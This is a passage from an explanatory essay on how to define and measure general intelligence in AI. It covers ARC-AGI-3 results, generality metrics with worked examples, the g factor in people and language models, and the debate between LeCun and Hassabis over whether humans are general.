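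Trouble perceiving the games, rather than learning them, may explain some of the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the withheld games, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. The text versions weren't exact copies, and the public games are easier, so this doesn't prove that the model could learn all along. But it fits the conclusion in the title of a November paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

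The foundation had argued the opposite in the spring. One model's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97 per cent when it was given a strategy written by researchers, so it could evidently see the grid well enough. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the strategy. Both sides may be right about different games. Either way, a score near zero was weaker evidence of an inability to learn than it seemed.

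A high score could also be misleading if a model had practised on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Google model solving one of them used the correct code for the colours, although nobody had told it the code. The new games are meant to be too varied for such practice to help much, and the foundation keeps most of them private, but it can't rule out practice on similar games. Practice affects people's scores too, since someone who has played video games for years probably learns a new one faster.

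The foundation's measure also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's best-scoring run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while each human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. Astra learned with fewer actions than people did, but at a far higher cost.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and a typical human attempt took only about seven minutes. An apprentice electrician learns from other people over years, and has to remember what she learned from one day to the next. ARC-AGI-3 gives good evidence that Astra can quickly work out something new, but very little evidence about whether it could complete an apprenticeship.

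### When the list of jobs changes

New occupations can reveal that a machine has only a bundle of acquired skills, but they also create a practical problem for the job standard. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) argues that once machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. A thousand years ago most people worked in farming, and nobody could have imagined a software developer. Togelius finds it absurd to claim that a machine would be better than us at work we invented in response to that machine.

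Suppose machines can do work that earns people $60 of every $100 in wages, so they pass the job standard. Ten years later, competition from machines has cut what people earn from that work to $15. People still earn $40 from other old jobs, and they earn $45 from new jobs that the machines can't do. The machines have lost none of their skill, but they now fail the standard because the work they can do earns people only $15 of every $100.

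This is a strong objection to counting acquired skills, but a weaker one to judging machines by what they can learn. If a machine could learn each new occupation as quickly as people do, inventing occupations wouldn't exclude it from work for long. People keeping some of the work wouldn't prove much either because, as the Foresight Institute points out, people and machines could both gain from dividing the work even if machines were better at all of it. For example, a surgeon who cooks better than the hospital's cook still leaves the cooking to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre.

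Togelius also imagines sending a language model back to the distant past, where it could give advice but couldn't milk a cow or harvest wheat. He concludes that the economic definition depends on a particular time and culture. The nurse would also arrive with few useful skills, but she could learn to milk a cow within days, whereas the model couldn't, partly because it has no hands.

Fixing the list of jobs at a date such as 2018 would stop it from changing, but engineers could then program a machine to do those jobs one by one. A better test would use occupations that appeared only after the engineers had finished the machine, and would give the machine the same training as people entering those occupations. The changes that Togelius describes would then supply new occupations for the test.

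## What does human variation show about general and narrow intelligence?

The nurse would have few useful skills in the distant past but would be just as intelligent, so a list of the work she can do is a poor description of her intelligence. "Human level" isn't much better, because it covers three things: breadth (how many kinds of task someone can do), level (how well they do them) and reliability (how often they succeed). Here are three invented office assistants.

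| | Kinds of task mastered | Quality of successful work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 10 of 10 | adequate | 95% |
| Gus | 2 of 10 | outstanding | 95% |
| Hana | 10 of 10 | outstanding | 50% |

Each of them looks impressive in at least one column and worse than somebody else in another. A firm with one employee needs Fay, but a large firm can give Gus his two kinds of task and hire other people for the rest. Hana is useful for work that someone can check quickly, such as slogan ideas, but not for the payroll.

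OpenAI's charter specifies how much work a system must be able to do ("most") and how well it must do it ("outperform"), but not how reliably. Chen and colleagues require "sufficient breadth and depth" without giving a figure for either, and they also leave out reliability.

The word "human" is also unclear without a reference group. Majumdar (2026) concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. Even with a reference group, someone must still decide how much each column matters.

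### Capability and generality

One way to separate level from breadth is to arrange tasks by difficulty and see where someone succeeds. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call an agent (a person, animal or machine) fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, they define:

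- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- generality: Γ = 1 ÷ S

Capability is the area under the agent's success curve, starting at difficulty 0. The moment is also an integral from difficulty 0, but it gives more weight to success on harder tasks, so swapping an easy success for a hard one raises the moment without changing capability.

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the same number of tasks at every level. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5, its moment is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its moment is 25, its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The table adds two more agents.

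| Agent | Average score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | 50% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only the tasks above 5 | 50% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Solves everything up to 2 | 20% | 2 | 0 | infinite |

An examiner who looked only at average scores could not tell the first three agents apart. The last agent is much less capable than the others, but as general as the first.

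No real person fails so abruptly. Suppose the nurse solves everything up to difficulty 4 and half the tasks from 4 to 6. Her capability is then 5, and her spread and generality are both 1. One of her patients solves everything up to difficulty 1 and half the tasks from 1 to 3, so his capability is 2, but his spread and generality are also 1. He is as general as the nurse, and five times as general as the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty, although that agent is far more capable than he is.

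The patient would fail at most skilled jobs because they include difficult tasks. Under the job standard, he would therefore rate much the same as a narrow system, even though he can do nearly every kind of simple task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether we can conceive of a similar machine, an assistant that does a wide range of simple things and nothing else. If we can, a machine could have general intelligence long before it reached the level of a typical worker.

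They found that, in practice, high capability does not always go with high generality. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns scored very well but were less general than most of the people, because they failed some easy series that followed other patterns. In another experiment, 496 people tried to find the best routes through 23 mazes, and capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03).

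However, the measure doesn't separate breadth from reliability. The agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty could be like Gus, who always succeeds in some subjects and always fails in others, or like Hana, who succeeds at any task half the time. Both have the same curve, so an examiner would have to repeat each task to tell them apart.

The result also depends on how the examiner measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. They used two measures of how hard each flower was to classify, and the most general program under one measure was not the most general under the other. The choice of measure matters even more when we compare people with machines. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers is hard if we measure difficulty by how many people can do it in their heads, but easy if we measure it by how many steps a computer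 needs.

### What the general factor shows

Psychologists use the word "general" differently. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, called g, lay behind the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the share is:

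share = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, one factor accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 10 per cent, the share of a single test.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of this well-established pattern. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have linked it to the speed of the brain or to a particular network within it. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because the tests share some of these. Abilities may also strengthen one another as a child develops. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, which then makes reading easier. In the last two explanations, g is a summary of the scores, like a price index, and doesn't cause anything.

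Whatever causes it, the general factor describes differences between people. If everyone were an exact copy of the nurse, their scores would not differ, so there would be no general factor, but everyone would be as intelligent as she is. A set of calculators ranging from excellent to faulty would show a strong general factor, because the better ones would do better at addition, division and square roots, even though they can only do arithmetic. In the maze experiment, no single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variation, but some of the people were very general by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure.

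Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models and usually find a stronger one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 per cent for recent leading models. However, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues identified three separable factors across 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

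A strong factor among models doesn't necessarily mean that any of them has a general ability. Krakauer points out that models aren't a natural population, because each company designs its new models to improve on its old ones. These invented scores show how that can produce a correlation.

| Model | Year | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
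| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the law and programming scores have a correlation of about 0.95. But within each year, the model that is better at law is worse at programming, so the correlation comes entirely from progress over time.

Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that companies tune them to do well on known tests. Ilić and Gignac suspect that their figure was also inflated because their tests were too alike. They declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they would expect true AGI to show in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. Unlike the human population, a sample of machines can include whatever someone chooses to add, and adding a hundred copies of a chess program can completely change its general factor.

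It is equally risky to infer from a weaker factor that models are becoming narrower. In Krakauer's data, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) concludes from this that larger models have brought "increasing specialization, not increasing generality". But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few to confirm a change. Even a real fall wouldn't support the conclusion, because C and D are each far better than A and B at both subjects, whether or not the model that is better at law is also better at programming.

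### Is generality a matter of degree?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat generality as a real property that individuals have to different degrees. Three cases illustrate this view and two rival ones: the nurse, a chess program, and a language model that writes expert tax opinions but sometimes miscounts the chairs in a photograph. In this hypothetical comparison, chess makes up 1 per cent of the tasks at every difficulty, and the language model solves 90 per cent of tasks up to difficulty 6 and 60 per cent of harder ones.

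| Case | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess program | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language model | 7.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The chess program absurdly appears as general as the nurse, because it solves so few tasks that its successes can't spread much. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deal with this by also comparing an agent's spread with the spreads possible at its capability. On their adjusted scale, an agent scores +1 if it solves every task up to some difficulty, 0 if it solves the same share at every difficulty, and −1 if it solves only the hardest tasks. The nurse then scores close to +1 and the chess program 0, with the language model in between.

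This view gives sensible results in each case. The nurse has broad abilities at a moderate level, the chess program has almost no abilities outside chess, and the language model is more capable than the nurse but less general. Nobody needs to decide whether the model is general enough unless they have to apply a definition with a pass mark.

But the verdicts hold only for this list of tasks. If the list contained only chess problems, the program could be perfectly general. On one test designed to compare people with machines, a group of simple learning programs was about as capable as a group of people and more general. Majumdar therefore argues that calling a system AGI means nothing until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Even then, a very small change to the mix of tasks may disqualify the system.

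Majumdar's first point is right, but it doesn't mean that generality isn't real. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the roads, but a buyer can still learn something from a test on a typical mix of them. The second point applies mainly to definitions with a pass mark. A system that scores 50.1 per cent when it needs 50 may fail after a tiny change to the tasks. But if each task is scored from 0 to 1, replacing 1 per cent of the tasks can change the system's average score by at most one percentage point.

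### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that generality comes in degrees but deny that we can reduce it to one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. There are countless goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each should count. One formula could give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

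These invented scores out of 100 show how the choice of weights can decide the result.

| | Nurse | Language model | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with people | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Written work | 40 | 95 | 0 |
| Work with the hands | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Total if they count for 40, 20, 39 and 1 per cent | 67 | 41 | 1 |
| Total if they count for 20, 70, 9 and 1 per cent | 50 | 77 | 1 |

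The nurse ranks above the language model under one set of weights and below it under the other. The chess program is last both times. If the other three kinds of task counted equally, the program would come first only if chess made up more than half of the total weight. So we can confidently say that the nurse is broader than the chess program, even if there is no fact about whether she is more intelligent overall than the language model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrow compared with us by almost any plausible measure.

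Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it works and behaves like ours, so the word doesn't imply that ours is better. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard for AGI.

In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, neither one bizarre mistake, like the miscounted chairs, nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence. Critics of image-recognition programs often show that a change too small for a person to see can make a program mislabel a picture, and they infer that it never understood the picture. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't notice.

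They say that such errors are not decisive "on their own". If the model could not count anything, follow a story or read a timetable, it would be able to achieve a much smaller range of goals. One failure suggests a gap, and an examiner has to test many other tasks to find out how large it is.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing about people. They agree with the psychologist Howard Gardner that human intellectual skills are poorly correlated, but Spearman's pattern has appeared in many sets of tests and many populations. They could reply that these tests leave out much of what the mind does, such as seeing a cluttered room correctly or grasping a cup. Their argument about machines doesn't depend on Gardner being right, because the correlations found in people may not hold for systems built differently.

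### Are people general at all?

On a podcast in December 2025, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He had said earlier, in a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that human intelligence is "quite specialized". He and three colleagues set out the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people are good only at the kinds of task that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

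Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it, because ordinary computers beat him easily. They also mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for us and hard for machines, while the reverse is true of chess. They think we assume a task is simple because it is easy for us.

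Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, because no single learning method works best for every problem. But he said the human brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He was defending the generality of people more than of today's machines, and Fortune (2026) reports that a month later he called current AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

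Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but that fraction can include most of the problems people actually meet. Suppose a bookkeeper has to approve or reject invoices using five yes-or-no facts about each. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for deciding. Nearly all of these rules are lists of 32 answers with no pattern to learn. A bookkeeper who could learn only the rules that follow a pattern would know a tiny share of the total, but she could still handle almost any rule that a firm would use.

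Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time has the opposite problem of making too many things count as general. With enough time and memory, an old laptop could try every possible program until it found one that fitted the data, but nobody thinks this makes the laptop generally intelligent. His point about inventing chess is much better, since it concerns what people have done with limited brains. Ordinary people also learn bookkeeping, nursing and flying aircraft, which played no part in human evolution.

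The Carlsen example conflates level of skill with breadth. Losing to a computer shows that he plays chess worse than the computer does, but a narrow mind could do little besides play chess. The patient who could do nearly every simple task has general intelligence, even though a machine is better than he is at many of those tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object that it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it. This criticism is fair if general intelligence is defined as whatever people have, but not if it is defined as the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including new ones. The second definition doesn't mention people, so whether they have that ability is a question of fact.

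Yann LeCun and his colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They propose judging progress in AI by "how quickly and reliably" systems develop new competence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but with a higher target.

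The new term has some of the same problems as the old one. Goldfeder and colleagues say nobody can properly assess OpenAI's definition, because the number of tasks to test keeps growing. "Anything important" also covers a growing number of tasks, and somebody has to decide which ones are important. They reply that a definition based on learning has an obvious measure, the speed of adapting to new tasks. But an examiner would have to choose a sample of those tasks, and could just as well test performance on a sample of existing jobs.

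Goldfeder and colleagues consider the nurse, the chess program and the language model all specialised, so that word doesn't distinguish them. They do distinguish systems by the range of tasks each can learn and how fast it learns them. The nurse can learn many trades, while the chess program can't learn any. They care less about the language model's uneven abilities than about whether it could learn to count chairs without losing its skill in tax law. The Decoder reports that they expect little from models of this kind, because errors build up as a model's predictions get longer. This problem is much less severe if the model corrects its mistakes, as with the bookkeeper's 20 steps.

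| View | Nurse | Chess program | Uneven language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality is a matter of degree | general at a moderate level | almost no generality outside chess | more capable than the nurse but less general |
| Generality has many dimensions | broad in a familiar way | narrow by almost any measure | fairly broad in a strange way |
| Humans are specialised | specialised, but can learn other trades | specialised, and cannot learn other tasks | specialised, with its value depending on what it can learn |

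The three views disagree most about the language model. Someone who accepts the first would measure how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. Someone who accepts the second would profile its strengths and weaknesses without adding them into a total score. Someone who accepts the third, that of Goldfeder and colleagues, would give it something new to learn. Under all three views, the nurse doesn't need a second trade to be broader than the chess program.
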